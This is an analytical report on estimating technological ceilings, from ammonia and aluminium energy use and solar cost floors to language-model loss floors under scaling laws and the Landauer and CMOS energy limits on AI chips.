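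Ammonia, the basis of most nitrogen fertiliser, has the clearest record. The thermodynamic minimum is about 19 GJ per tonne, nearly all of which stays in the ammonia as chemical energy. The earliest plants used over 200 GJ, according to the trade publisher BCInsight (2023). New designs needed over 60 GJ in the 1960s and 28 GJ by the early 2000s, according to the UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2007). Headroom had fallen from more than 3 to about 1.5, and the IPCC concluded that the scope for further gains was limited.

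That forecast has held up. The best operating plants used 28.0–29.3 GJ in the early 2000s, and BCInsight still gives 28–30 GJ for the most modern ones in 2023. Energy use strongly affects the cost of making ammonia, so the stall is unlikely to reflect a lack of interest in reducing it. A continuous series would be stronger evidence, because a trade publisher's round figures may repeat older ones. The best plants stopped at 68% of the limit, so here too a practical constraint halted progress short of the thermodynamic limit.

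Aluminium smelters have more headroom. They pass a current through dissolved aluminium oxide, and each atom of metal needs three electrons, so every volt across the cell adds about 3 megawatt-hours (MWh) per tonne. Running the reaction and heating its ingredients takes roughly 2 volts, or about 6 MWh per tonne. AlCircle's *The geography of green aluminium* reports that smelters use 13–15 MWh, so their headroom is a little over 2. Much of the extra energy becomes heat as the current crosses the molten bath and the electrodes.

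In *The Energy Required to Produce Materials* (2013), Gutowski, Sahni and colleagues used such limits to check whether the makers of steel, cement, paper, plastics and aluminium could double their output by 2050 while halving their total energy use. This would require a 75% cut in energy per tonne. They found that only about a 50% cut was possible, even ignoring cost, which would leave total energy use unchanged if output doubled. MIT News reports that the thermodynamic minimum was a major constraint.

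Recycling partly avoids this limit, because melting scrap takes far less energy than extracting metal from ore. But Gutowski's team found that fast-growing developing countries have too little scrap for recycling to close the gap.

### Floor costs for solar power

Energy modellers also set limits on how far a technology could improve, with much worse results. The models that inform climate policy often assume Wright's law, under which each doubling of total production cuts the cost by a fixed percentage. Many modellers then added a floor cost, below which the price could never fall. In a simple form:

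cost = F + (C − F) × (1 − L)^d

F is the floor, C the starting cost, L the fraction saved per doubling and d the number of doublings. Suppose a solar panel starts at $100 and L is 20%. Without a floor, it costs $80 after one doubling and $11 after ten. With a floor of $50, it costs $90 after one doubling and $55 after ten. The floor cuts the first saving from $20 to $10, while the price is still well above the floor.

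Solar costs repeatedly fell below the floors that modellers had chosen. Way and colleagues also examined 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams for the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and no projection had costs falling by as much as 6% a year. Costs actually fell 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection would have left costs at 77% of their starting level, but they fell to about 20%.

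The modellers used cost floors to keep solar from supplying almost all the energy in their results. This tends to happen when a program minimises the cost of the energy system and takes into account that building more solar makes it cheaper. The teams also called their results projections, not forecasts. Other restrictions, such as limits on how fast countries could build, may account for part of the error.

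Still, Way and colleagues found no hard evidence in the papers that modellers cited for the floors they had chosen. Newer versions of the same models had lower floors, presumably because prices had fallen below the old ones. One team based its floor on the cost of the power conditioner, which prepares a panel's electricity for use. But power conditioners resemble inverters, which have become cheaper. The experts who set a limit for lithography in 1977 made a similar mistake when they assumed that lenses would stay as they were.

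Biomass may be an exception. It needs farmland, and if energy crops became too cheap, landowners would grow food instead. This is a reason to expect a minimum price, but the limit is economic rather than physical and would move with the price of food.

### Bypasses and pauses

Engineers got round most of the limits that applied to one design. This took about three years for the gate oxide and four decades for glass fibre. The gains also varied greatly. Jets eventually flew more than four times as fast as the 1939 piston record, while hafnium insulators brought only a modest electrical improvement. Knowing that an alternative exists is therefore a poor guide to when it will arrive or how much it will help.

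Bypasses may also explain why some cost records look smoother than the cases here. In a database of more than 100 technologies, Way and colleagues report no obvious sign that learning slows as a technology matures. In their own forecasts, they count onshore and offshore wind as one technology and all kinds of solar cell as another. If one kind of cell stalls and another takes over, the combined series keeps improving.

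This kind of extrapolation has a good record. Researchers tested it on 50 technologies with about 6,000 forecasts, each using only the data available at its starting date. For forecasts up to 20 years ahead, the errors were about as large as the method predicted. A forecaster should therefore have good evidence for a ceiling before using it to justify departing from such a trend. But the method needs a figure for future production, and in their tests on solar, wind and batteries, Way and colleagues used the production that actually occurred rather than a forecast of it.

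Some trends pause without any change of design. Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lighting did so for almost 20 years before recovering. Knowing the physical limit would have helped someone watching that plateau. A watt of white light gives at most about 350 lumens, the unit of visible brightness, and even today's best fluorescent tubes produce only around 100 per watt of electricity. The pause therefore happened with headroom of a factor of more than 3, so a recovery was possible but not certain.

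Small headroom did not rule out a recovery either. Error-correcting codes had a headroom of less than 2 when turbo codes arrived and progress resumed.

### Why the cases give no hit rate

Counting the rows of the table would give a very unreliable estimate of how often small headroom precedes a stall, because hindsight influenced the choice of cases. Suppose that 20 technologies stalled near a ceiling and another 20 slowed near one and then recovered. If historians write about 15 of the stalls and 5 of the recoveries, their readers will think that three quarters of such slowdowns are permanent, when only half are.

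Mistaken predictions of a ceiling are also easier to remember when the technology later became important. Engineers still tell stories about the predicted end of optical lithography because chips went on to transform the economy. The IPCC's correct remark about ammonia plants is not remembered in the same way. Other mistaken predictions may never be discovered, because investors believed them and stopped paying for the research that would have disproved them. These biases distort the record in different directions, so there is no simple way to adjust for them.

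The counting is also arbitrary. Chips appear in the table three times, but could just as well appear once or ten times. Whether a slowdown counts as a stall also depends on when the data end. French maize, for example, dropped off the list of stagnant crops within a few years.

A fair test would start with a list of technologies at some past date, record the ceilings experts had published by then, and follow every technology on the list. The solar projections come close to this, since modellers wrote them down in advance and nobody could drop the bad ones later. But the 2,905 failed projections came from nine teams with similar assumptions about one technology in one decade, so they are closer to one failure than to 2,905 separate ones.

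### Four questions about a claimed ceiling

Without a hit rate, a forecaster has to judge each ceiling individually. Four questions cover most of the errors in these cases.

1. *Is it derived independently?* Shannon's proof used no data on how codes had improved. Fries's life-expectancy limit of 85 came from extending past trends, and the solar floors apparently came from modellers' judgement.

2. *Does it cover every design?* Shannon's limit covers every code, but the scattering limit covers only glass. Anyone forecasting more than the one design also has to look at the alternatives.

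3. *Does it apply to the measure people care about?* Ammonia plants have little energy left to save, but the IPCC notes that they could emit much less carbon dioxide with hydrogen from cleaner sources. Aluminium made with hydropower can cause as little as 1–2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of metal, against 12–16 or more with coal, according to AlCircle. And while the transparency of glass fibre barely improved, Way and colleagues list optical fibre among the technologies that improved by as much as 40–50% a year.

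4. *How uncertain is it compared with the headroom?* If the estimated headroom is h and the ceiling could be wrong by a factor of u in either direction, the true headroom lies between h/u and h × u. In 1977 the lithography experts' figures implied a headroom of about 1.8, but by 1994 laboratories had beaten the supposed limit by a factor of 6. An estimate that poor could not show whether the technology was nearly finished or had a tenfold improvement ahead. A large headroom can tolerate a much vaguer ceiling. If the estimate is 1,000 and could be wrong by a factor of 10, at least a hundredfold improvement is still physically possible.

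## Language-model loss and its estimated floor

A language model's prediction error provably has a minimum, whereas energy modellers had no proof of a minimum cost for solar power. The minimum error is above zero if text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can calculate it for real text, so researchers estimate it by extending curves through the results of past models.

### Next-token prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually follow.

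The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

If the model gives the right token a probability of 100%, its loss on that token is 0, and if it gives 50%, the loss is 0.693 nats. One nat equals 1.44 bits. A lower loss is better, so the ceiling on performance is a floor under the loss.

Suppose half of all writers would continue a certain sentence with "tea" and the other half with "coffee". A model that gives each word 50% has an average loss of 0.693, and no model can do better. A model that gives tea 80% and coffee 20% has an average loss of 0.916, so its excess error is 0.223. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the loss of any model in this way:

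loss = entropy of the text + excess error of the model

The entropy is the average loss of a perfect predictor, one that knows the true probability of every continuation. Researchers call the entropy the irreducible loss and the excess error the reducible loss. The reducible loss is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

The floor applies to every model given the same text, just as Shannon's capacity applies to every code used on a channel. Engineers can calculate capacity from bandwidth and noise, but they can't calculate the entropy of English this way because it depends on probabilities that nobody knows.

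Researchers can calculate the floor for artificial languages. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small models on random walks through a network of 8,192 points joined by 53,292 links. Each point has about 13 links, and each step follows one at random, so no model can get its loss much below ln 13, or about 2.6 nats per step. For English, researchers have to infer the floor from the models' own losses.

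### The Chinchilla law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the excess error from the model's limited size, and the third is the excess from limited training data. The team then trained a larger model called Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. People now call the formula the Chinchilla law.

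In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to replicate the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they read 245 results off a published chart, using the colour of each point to recover its loss to within about 0.01. They left out five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest. The table shows the results of applying both sets of constants to Chinchilla, in nats per token. Small differences in the last digit are due to rounding.

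| | Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | Replication, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Excess from limited size | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Excess from limited data | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Distance to the floor | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Floor as a share of the loss | 88% | 92% |

The two estimates of the floor differ by only 7%, but in the replication Chinchilla is almost a third closer to the floor. Extra data would remove more of the remaining error than extra model size under the 2022 constants, but the two would help about equally under the 2024 constants.

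The replication is probably the better fit. The original team has confirmed that its fitting program stopped too early, because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, and the smaller result met the stopping condition too soon. The same fault made the published confidence intervals implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The 2022 constants also imply around 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the replication and the original team's other two methods give about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

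Even a sound fit leaves the floor, E, uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 1.76 to 1.88. If Chinchilla's loss is 1.974, its distance to the floor is between 0.10 and 0.22. An uncertainty of 3% in the floor therefore produces an uncertainty of almost 40% in the remaining distance.

### Why the law gives no date for a stall

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is roughly proportional to N × D. Multiplying a model's size and its data by ten therefore takes a hundred times the compute. The Chinchilla law predicts these losses:

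| Size and data, relative to Chinchilla | Compute | Distance to the floor (2024 constants) | Loss (2024 constants) | Loss (2022 constants) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.157 | 1.974 | 1.921 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.069 | 1.886 | 1.806 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.030 | 1.848 | 1.750 |

With the 2024 constants, each hundredfold increase in compute removes about 56% of the reducible loss, however little is left. Progress looks slower in the total loss, which falls by 0.088 with the first hundredfold increase and by only 0.039 with the second, but the formula stays the same throughout and has no point at which improvement stops.

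The law also relates loss to resources rather than time. If developers multiplied their compute by the same factor every year, the reducible loss would shrink by the same percentage every year. If they ran out of money, progress would stop at whatever loss they had reached. A shortage of text would create a higher, temporary floor. According to the 2024 constants, even an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.892.

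In the second row of the table, the 2022 constants give a loss of 1.806 for a model ten times Chinchilla's size trained on ten times its data. That is below the replication's floor of 1.817, so at least one of the two fits must be wrong for such a model. Training one on the same kind of text could show which.

Whether excess error follows a power law matters too, because an exponential approach to the floor would end much more abruptly. Barkeshli and colleagues compared the two curves in their own experiments, which included ordinary web text as well as random walks. When they varied the amount of data, the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller than the exponential's. When they varied model size, it was usually 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception. The models were small, so the comparison doesn't show that the power law holds near the floor.

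### The entropy of English

In 1951 Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people read part of a text and guess the next character. He used their success to set bounds on the entropy. With 26 letters and a space, each character could carry up to 4.8 bits. Shannon's estimate was about 1 bit, so roughly 80% of printed English is redundant, according to *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026).

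Shannon thought that the entropy per character levelled off once readers had seen about 100 characters. The engineer Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that Shannon's data fitted a continuing decline, in proportion to one over the square root of the context length. If that decline continued indefinitely, the entropy per character, and therefore the floor on loss, would approach zero.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the game with four language models in place of people. On average, a model's loss on a text can't be lower than the text's entropy, so each measured loss is an upper bound on that entropy. With 100 characters of context, the models' results on web text were within Shannon's bounds. But the loss kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context they tested, with no sign of a plateau. Beyond 1,000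 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly, although different organisations had trained them.

The decline was much slower than expected from Hilberg's square root, so a floor of zero remains speculative. The decline may occur because a reader gradually works out a document's topic and style, which should eventually finish and leave a plateau. According to Scheibner and colleagues, any such plateau must lie below half a bit per character for at least some kinds of text.

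Loss on poetry seemed to level off, at a higher value than loss on web text or Wikipedia. This could be a property of poems, or the models may have been trained on fewer of them. A model trained on a particular web page might also start to recall it after a few thousand characters, which would make the text look more predictable than it is to a first-time reader. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations.

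Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, connect the effect of context with the effect of training data. Their argument has four steps:

1. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, in proportion to n^−β.
2. A training set of P tokens contains random noise of about 1/√P, so a model can learn only the links that are stronger than this.
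3. The greatest distance at which a model can use context therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)).
4. The entropy that remains when a reader knows the last n tokens falls towards its long-run value in proportion to n^−γ. Combining this with the previous step, the excess loss falls in proportion to P^(−γ/(2β)).

The β here is different from the one in the Chinchilla law. The team measured γ as 0.325 for a collection of simple children's stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles, so doubling the context removes 20% of the excess entropy for the stories and 17% for the articles. They then trained models from scratch on each collection, and the losses fell at close to the predicted rates.

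This theory explains how fast the loss falls without requiring an estimate of its final value. It also implies that a model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, sets a separate floor on the loss. This floor is a conditional ceiling in the sense used for engines and fibres, and developers can lower it by lengthening the window.

### Different floors that fit the same data

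The floor and the exponents of a scaling law can compensate for each other, as the ceiling and the midpoint of a logistic curve can. If the data stop well above both floors, a curve with a high floor and a steep approach can look like one with a low floor and a gentle approach.

Some earlier work left the floor out altogether, which Barkeshli and colleagues found can easily make the exponents too small by more than a factor of two. The error grows as models approach the floor. With the 2024 constants, a hundred times Chinchilla's compute would cut the total loss by 4.4%, an exponent of about 0.01, while the reducible loss would fall with an exponent of about 0.18. An analyst who assumed no floor would therefore expect very slow progress without end, rather than rapid progress over the short distance that remains.

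In a standard fit, a program starts from thousands of different guesses at the constants, improves each guess until the error stops falling, and reports the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, point out that the program may miss the best fit and does not show whether very different constants would fit almost as well.

To check for both, they rewrote the formula so that raising any constant raises every predicted loss in the data. The smallest and largest values in a range of constants then give the smallest and largest losses that the range can predict. If even these leave too large an error, the program can discard the whole range. It splits the remaining ranges in half and repeats the test until it can prove that no undiscovered fit is much better than the one it has.

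Mlodozeniec and Frei compared two fits to artificial data, both within 1% of the smallest possible error. When extrapolated to around 300 times the scale of the data, one fit predicted that reaching the same loss would take 74.6 times as much compute as the other predicted. They also examined four real collections of training runs, including the Chinchilla data that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. For each collection, constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit gave compute requirements that differed by factors of 14 to 146.

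Those factors are partly due to poor searching, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. A better search would narrow the range, but the artificial example shows that the ambiguity can remain even then. If training compute doubled every year, a factor of 14 would shift a forecast by almost four years, and a factor of 146 would shift it by more than seven.

The choice of formula adds uncertainty too. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the Chinchilla law has little theoretical support and often fits worse than a small neural network trained to predict the losses. They recommend using such a network to decide how to divide compute between size and data. That is sensible for planning a training run, but a forecaster estimating the floor still needs a formula with a term for it.

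### A floor for recent web text

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made one of the most recent estimates of the floor, using web pages collected in August 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had been trained on them. They measured loss per byte (usually one character in plain English text) to compare models that split text into tokens differently.

They fitted 28 groups of similar models from five families, with no model larger than about 15 billion parameters. They assumed the same floor for all the families but let each approach it at its own rate. They then tried different floors and kept those whose squared error was within about 26% of the minimum. The best-fitting floor was 0.317 nats per byte, and the floors they kept ranged from 0.260 to 0.352.

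Two openly available models already had losses below the top of that range on the same pages, 0.334 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and 0.340 for Kimi-K2-Base. A floor cannot be higher than a loss that some model has achieved, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues lowered the top of the range to 0.334. The table shows how far DeepSeek's model, the best they tested, is from the floor under each assumption.

| Assumed floor | Nats per byte | Distance of the best open model | Share of its loss that is reducible |
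|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 0.260 | 0.074 | 22% |
| Best fit | 0.317 | 0.016 | 5% |
| High end, lowered to the best measured loss | 0.334 | 0 | 0% |

The best open model's loss on this text could therefore be almost at its floor, or more than a fifth of it could still be removed. The last row shows zero because the researchers set the top of the range equal to that model's loss, so the zero isn't evidence that the model is perfect. A better model would lower the top of the range again.

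The floor can be no higher than the lowest loss a model has reached, but measured losses can't rule out a much lower floor. Only the fitted curves suggest a minimum, and they are based on models much less accurate than the best ones.

A model's loss can fall below an estimated floor. An earlier fit to C4, a large collection of web text from 2019, put the floor at 0.437 nats per byte. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used this value to compare two formulas, but two models they tested had lower losses, of 0.430 and 0.417. Either the fitted floor was too high or the models had seen some of the text in training. If they had seen it, their measured loss could be below the true entropy, because memorised text is easier to predict.

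The floor also changes with the amount of context. In a separate experiment on educational web pages, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues limited every model to 512 bytes of context. Their working floor was 0.593 bits per byte, compared with 0.458 bits (0.317 nats) for the recent pages with longer context, though part of this difference comes from the type of text. With so little context, Kimi's model had a lower loss than DeepSeek's, so which model was best also depended on the setting.

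### What the floor limits

A figure for "the entropy of English" means little without knowing the type of text. Zhong and colleagues measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token on 925 Reddit stories. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's estimate of 1 bit. DeepSeek's 0.48 bits per byte on recent web pages is less than half of Shannon's estimate, but this doesn't mean Shannon was wrong, because the web pages are a different kind of text and the model could usually see far more than 100 characters.

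The figure also depends on how software splits text into tokens. A loss of 0.334 nats per byte is 1.34 nats per token if a token averages four bytes, and 1.67 if it averages five. Chinchilla's floor of 1.817 nats per token therefore doesn't apply to a model with a different vocabulary, even on the same text.

The floor limits how well a model can predict text, which is different from what it can do. Under the 2024 constants, Chinchilla had reached 92% of its floor, about as close as glass fibre was to its limit in 1985, shortly before progress in fibre nearly stopped for decades. Language models nevertheless became much more useful after that. Four years later, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) described leading models as near-perfect at code generation and grade-school mathematics.

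Majumdar argues that some tasks have unavoidable error of their own. He defines a ceiling on reliability as

reliability ceiling = 1 − (uncertainty about the answer after reading the prompt ÷ uncertainty before)

If there are 16 equally likely answers and the prompt narrows them to two, the uncertainty falls from 4 bits to 1 and the ceiling is 75%. No model can beat this, because it sees only the prompt and cannot create information that the prompt lacks. He distinguishes three kinds of task:

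- In *fully verifiable* tasks, such as arithmetic and formal proofs, the prompt determines the answer and the ceiling is 100%.
- In *ideally verifiable* tasks, such as medical diagnosis, some necessary information is missing, but a search or another test could supply it.
- In *unverifiable* tasks, such as creative writing, the right answer depends on taste, so some uncertainty remains however much information the model gets.

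In tasks such as programming, the irreducible loss does not limit how often a model can succeed. Many programs can meet the same specification, with different variable names and layouts. A model cannot predict exactly which one a particular programmer wrote, so its loss stays above zero, but it could still write a correct program every time.

The evidence for lower ceilings on other tasks is weaker. Majumdar looked for standard tests on which the five best scores were close together, which might mean that models had reached a limit. The top scores were nearly perfect on the mathematics tests he found, but well below the maximum on most of the writing tests. But scores can also be close because the models had similar training or because graders disagree. His basic measure also treats one particular text as the target, so a different but equally good poem would count as an error, although some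 of his later results allow a range of acceptable answers.

A small reduction in loss can reflect a large gain in skill. Suppose that one token in 1,000 depends on a difficult inference, and that a model raises the probability it gives to the right token from 1% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.1 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045 nats. Chinchilla's total loss would drop by about 0.2%, even though the model would have gone from almost always failing at the inference to usually succeeding. A small gain in accuracy at each step can also let a system complete much longer tasks.

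One theory of scaling laws is consistent with this. Barkeshli and colleagues explain that if predicting text requires many separate skills, a few often and most rarely, learning them produces a power law in the loss. Skills learned later would reduce the average loss less because they are needed less often, but they might be just as useful. However, the same researchers also found power laws in models trained on random walks, which involve no rare skills, so a smooth loss curve is not good evidence for the theory.

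The remaining reductions could also come from trivia, such as the standard wording at the bottom of web pages. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about where errors persist by comparing models that differed only in their random starting points or the order of their training data. As the models got larger, their disagreements shrank quickly on easy tokens and more slowly on hard ones. But a token counted as hard if a reference model was unsure about it, so a hard token could be a difficult step in a proof or a stranger's surname.

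## Energy limits on AI computing

The minimum energy for computing is better established than the lower limit on a language model's loss, because physicists can derive it from the second law of thermodynamics without measuring any chip. But today's chips use millions of times more energy than that minimum, so a forecaster also needs to estimate roughly how much of the gap engineers could close.

### Landauer's principle

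In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit could be in either of two states, and after a computer resets it to 0 only one state is possible. Gammaitoni (2018), in *Beating the Landauer's limit by trading energy with uncertainty*, shows that this lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat:

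minimum heat per erased bit = kT × ln 2

At 300 K (27 °C), the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, tested Landauer's principle with a microscopic particle that could sit in either of two neighbouring traps, so its position stored one bit. They reset the bit many times and measured the heat released. When they reset it slowly, the average heat settled at Landauer's minimum. A computer has to erase bits quickly, so it will release more heat than this.

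The formula assumes that every reset works. Gammaitoni calculates that allowing 20% of resets to fail lowers the minimum to about a quarter of its usual value. The formula also assumes that the two states are the same size. According to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), experimenters have used traps of different sizes to erase bits for less than kT ln 2 on average.

Cooling a chip lowers the minimum energy it needs to compute, but the energy used for refrigeration cancels the saving. A refrigerator has to pump the chip's heat back up to room temperature, and by Carnot's theorem even an ideal one uses as much energy as the colder chip saves.

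### Why reversible computing is exempt

Landauer's principle applies to erasing bits, and a computer can in theory calculate without erasing any. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the gate has lost the information about which pair it received.

A Toffoli gate takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again undoes the calculation, so no information is lost. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) states that such reversible computations have no known minimum energy in classical physics. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a supporting experiment in which researchers moved charge through a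 resistor without erasing information and measured much less heat than kT ln 2.

A reversible computer has to store its intermediate results until it can undo them, and if it runs out of memory, it has to erase something. Demaine and colleagues report that general methods for making any program reversible can require the square of the original memory or exponentially more time, though some methods compromise between the two. The circuits must also move charge gradually instead of dumping it, which would mean redesigning the chip.

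Reversible computing would therefore bypass Landauer's limit. Engineers at MIT have built reversible processors, and AMD has used a related technique in the clock circuits of some commercial chips since 2012, with a reported energy saving of 24%. This work is useful, but it is far from producing a reversible AI chip.

### The CMOS estimate, step by step

Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors switch by charging and discharging, and the stored energy turns into heat each time. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS could become, measured in FLOP per joule. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. They assumed numbers of only four bits, which are very coarse but accurate enough for some AI work. Their model adds two costs:

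energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance × wire length × wires × voltage²)

The first bracket covers the transistors, and the second covers the wires between them. The capacitance is per metre of wire.

| Quantity | Lowest plausible value | Highest plausible value |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Transistor switches per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
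| Wire capacitance | 20 picofarads per metre | 200 picofarads per metre |
| Average length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

The *energy per switch* has to be well above Landauer's minimum, kT ln 2, because of the same warm electrons that make transistors leak. If the energy barrier were only that high, an electron would have about an even chance of crossing it, and the bit would be useless. Ho and colleagues therefore allow 10 to 100 times more. (They print Landauer's minimum as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but their range is too wide for this to matter.) *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the floor for reliable logic at about 100 kT, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is within Ho and colleagues' range. It adds that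 neural networks tolerate some errors and could go lower.

The estimate of the *number of switches* starts from a circuit that multiplies two four-bit numbers. This circuit needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth, or 30, switch in any one operation. Real chips also have a lot of other circuitry. Dividing the H100's 80 billion transistors by the number of 16-bit operations it performs per clock cycle gives about 148,000 transistors per operation.

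*Wire capacitance* has stayed near 200 picofarads per metre since at least 2007, and the lower value assumes an optimistic tenfold improvement. To estimate *wire length*, the researchers multiplied the smallest plausible distances between gates (2.5 to 38 nm) by five, which is roughly the ratio of wire length to gate distance in current chips. In theory a transistor can switch at a *voltage* of 0.036 volts, but they doubted that complex logic would work at that level, partly because the "on" and "off" states would be so similar.

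If each quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, switching uses about 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP and the wires use about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which together allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value from every range, with some allowance for correlations between the quantities, and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. This is lower than the midpoint estimate because a draw that gives high energy use for either the transistors or the wires is enough to make the total high.

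The results had a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 5 either way. Much of this spread comes from the number of switches, which depends on circuit design. Landauer's principle firmly constrains only the energy per switch. The estimate is therefore a conditional ceiling, based partly on physics and partly on judgement. In this respect it falls between the 1999 forecast for the gate oxide and the 1977 forecast for lithography.

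The estimate may also be too optimistic, because it includes only short wires near the arithmetic circuits. Reading one bit from a separate memory chip currently takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 500 times as much energy as one operation on it. A chip has to reuse each number many times to keep the fetching energy per operation small.

### From a factor of 207 to a date

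The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule on 16-bit numbers. To compare this with the four-bit limit, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, since a simple multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. A 16-bit multiplication then needs 16 times the energy of a four-bit one, which puts the 16-bit limit at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency.

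A factor of 207 is 7.7 doublings. The researchers cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work. At that rate, the headroom would run out in about 21 years, in the mid-2040s. The spread of 0.7 orders of magnitude shifts that date by about 6 years either way. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds a doubling every two years, which would use up the same headroom in about 15 years.

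These dates assume that efficiency improves without slowing until it reaches the limit, but steam plants and several other technologies slowed before reaching theirs. The dates are better read as the latest the present trend can last, if the estimated ceiling is right.

Growth in energy efficiency has already slowed once. According to figures that Ho and colleagues quote, efficiency doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards. The CMOS ceiling can't explain this slowdown, because even the H100 has reached only about 0.5% of the estimated limit, where the logistic equation would reduce growth by 0.5%. A likelier cause is the end of Dennard scaling, when supply voltages stopped falling.

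### Headroom of the 2025 and 2026 chips

Chip makers often advertise "sparse" performance, which can double the figure by counting calculations the chip skips because some of the numbers are zero. The table uses only "dense" performance, in which the chip does all the arithmetic, and compares the efficiency at each precision with the limit for that precision. Efficiency is in trillions of FLOP per joule at the chip's maximum rated power.

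| Nvidia chip | Rated power | 16-bit efficiency | 16-bit headroom | 4-bit efficiency | 4-bit headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1.4 | 207 | – | – |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 2.3 | 130 | 9 | 520 |
| B300 | 1,200 W | 1.9 | 160 | 11 | 420 |
| Rubin, 2026 | 1,800–2,300 W | 1.7–2.2 | 130–170 | 15–19 | 240–310 |

The B200 figures come from the cloud company Verda, and the B300 figures from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*. For Rubin, NVIDIA gives a speed of 35 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per second in training, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists 4 × 10¹⁵ for 16-bit numbers. Rubin's power range comes from Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026).

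In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, which came out four years earlier. Doubling every 2.7 years would have made it 2.8 times as efficient. Most of the recent improvement has come from using fewer bits per number, and designers may have neglected 16-bit performance because customers now want four-bit arithmetic. The gains from reducing bits will run out soon, since each number needs at least one bit.

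The headroom is larger at four bits because real chips gain less from shorter numbers than the square rule predicts. Under that rule, going from 16 bits to four should improve energy efficiency by a factor of 16, but the B200 improves by a factor of 4 and Rubin by about 9. If the rule overstates the gain, the 16-bit limit is higher than 2.9 × 10¹⁴, or the four-bit limit is lower than 4.7 × 10¹⁵.

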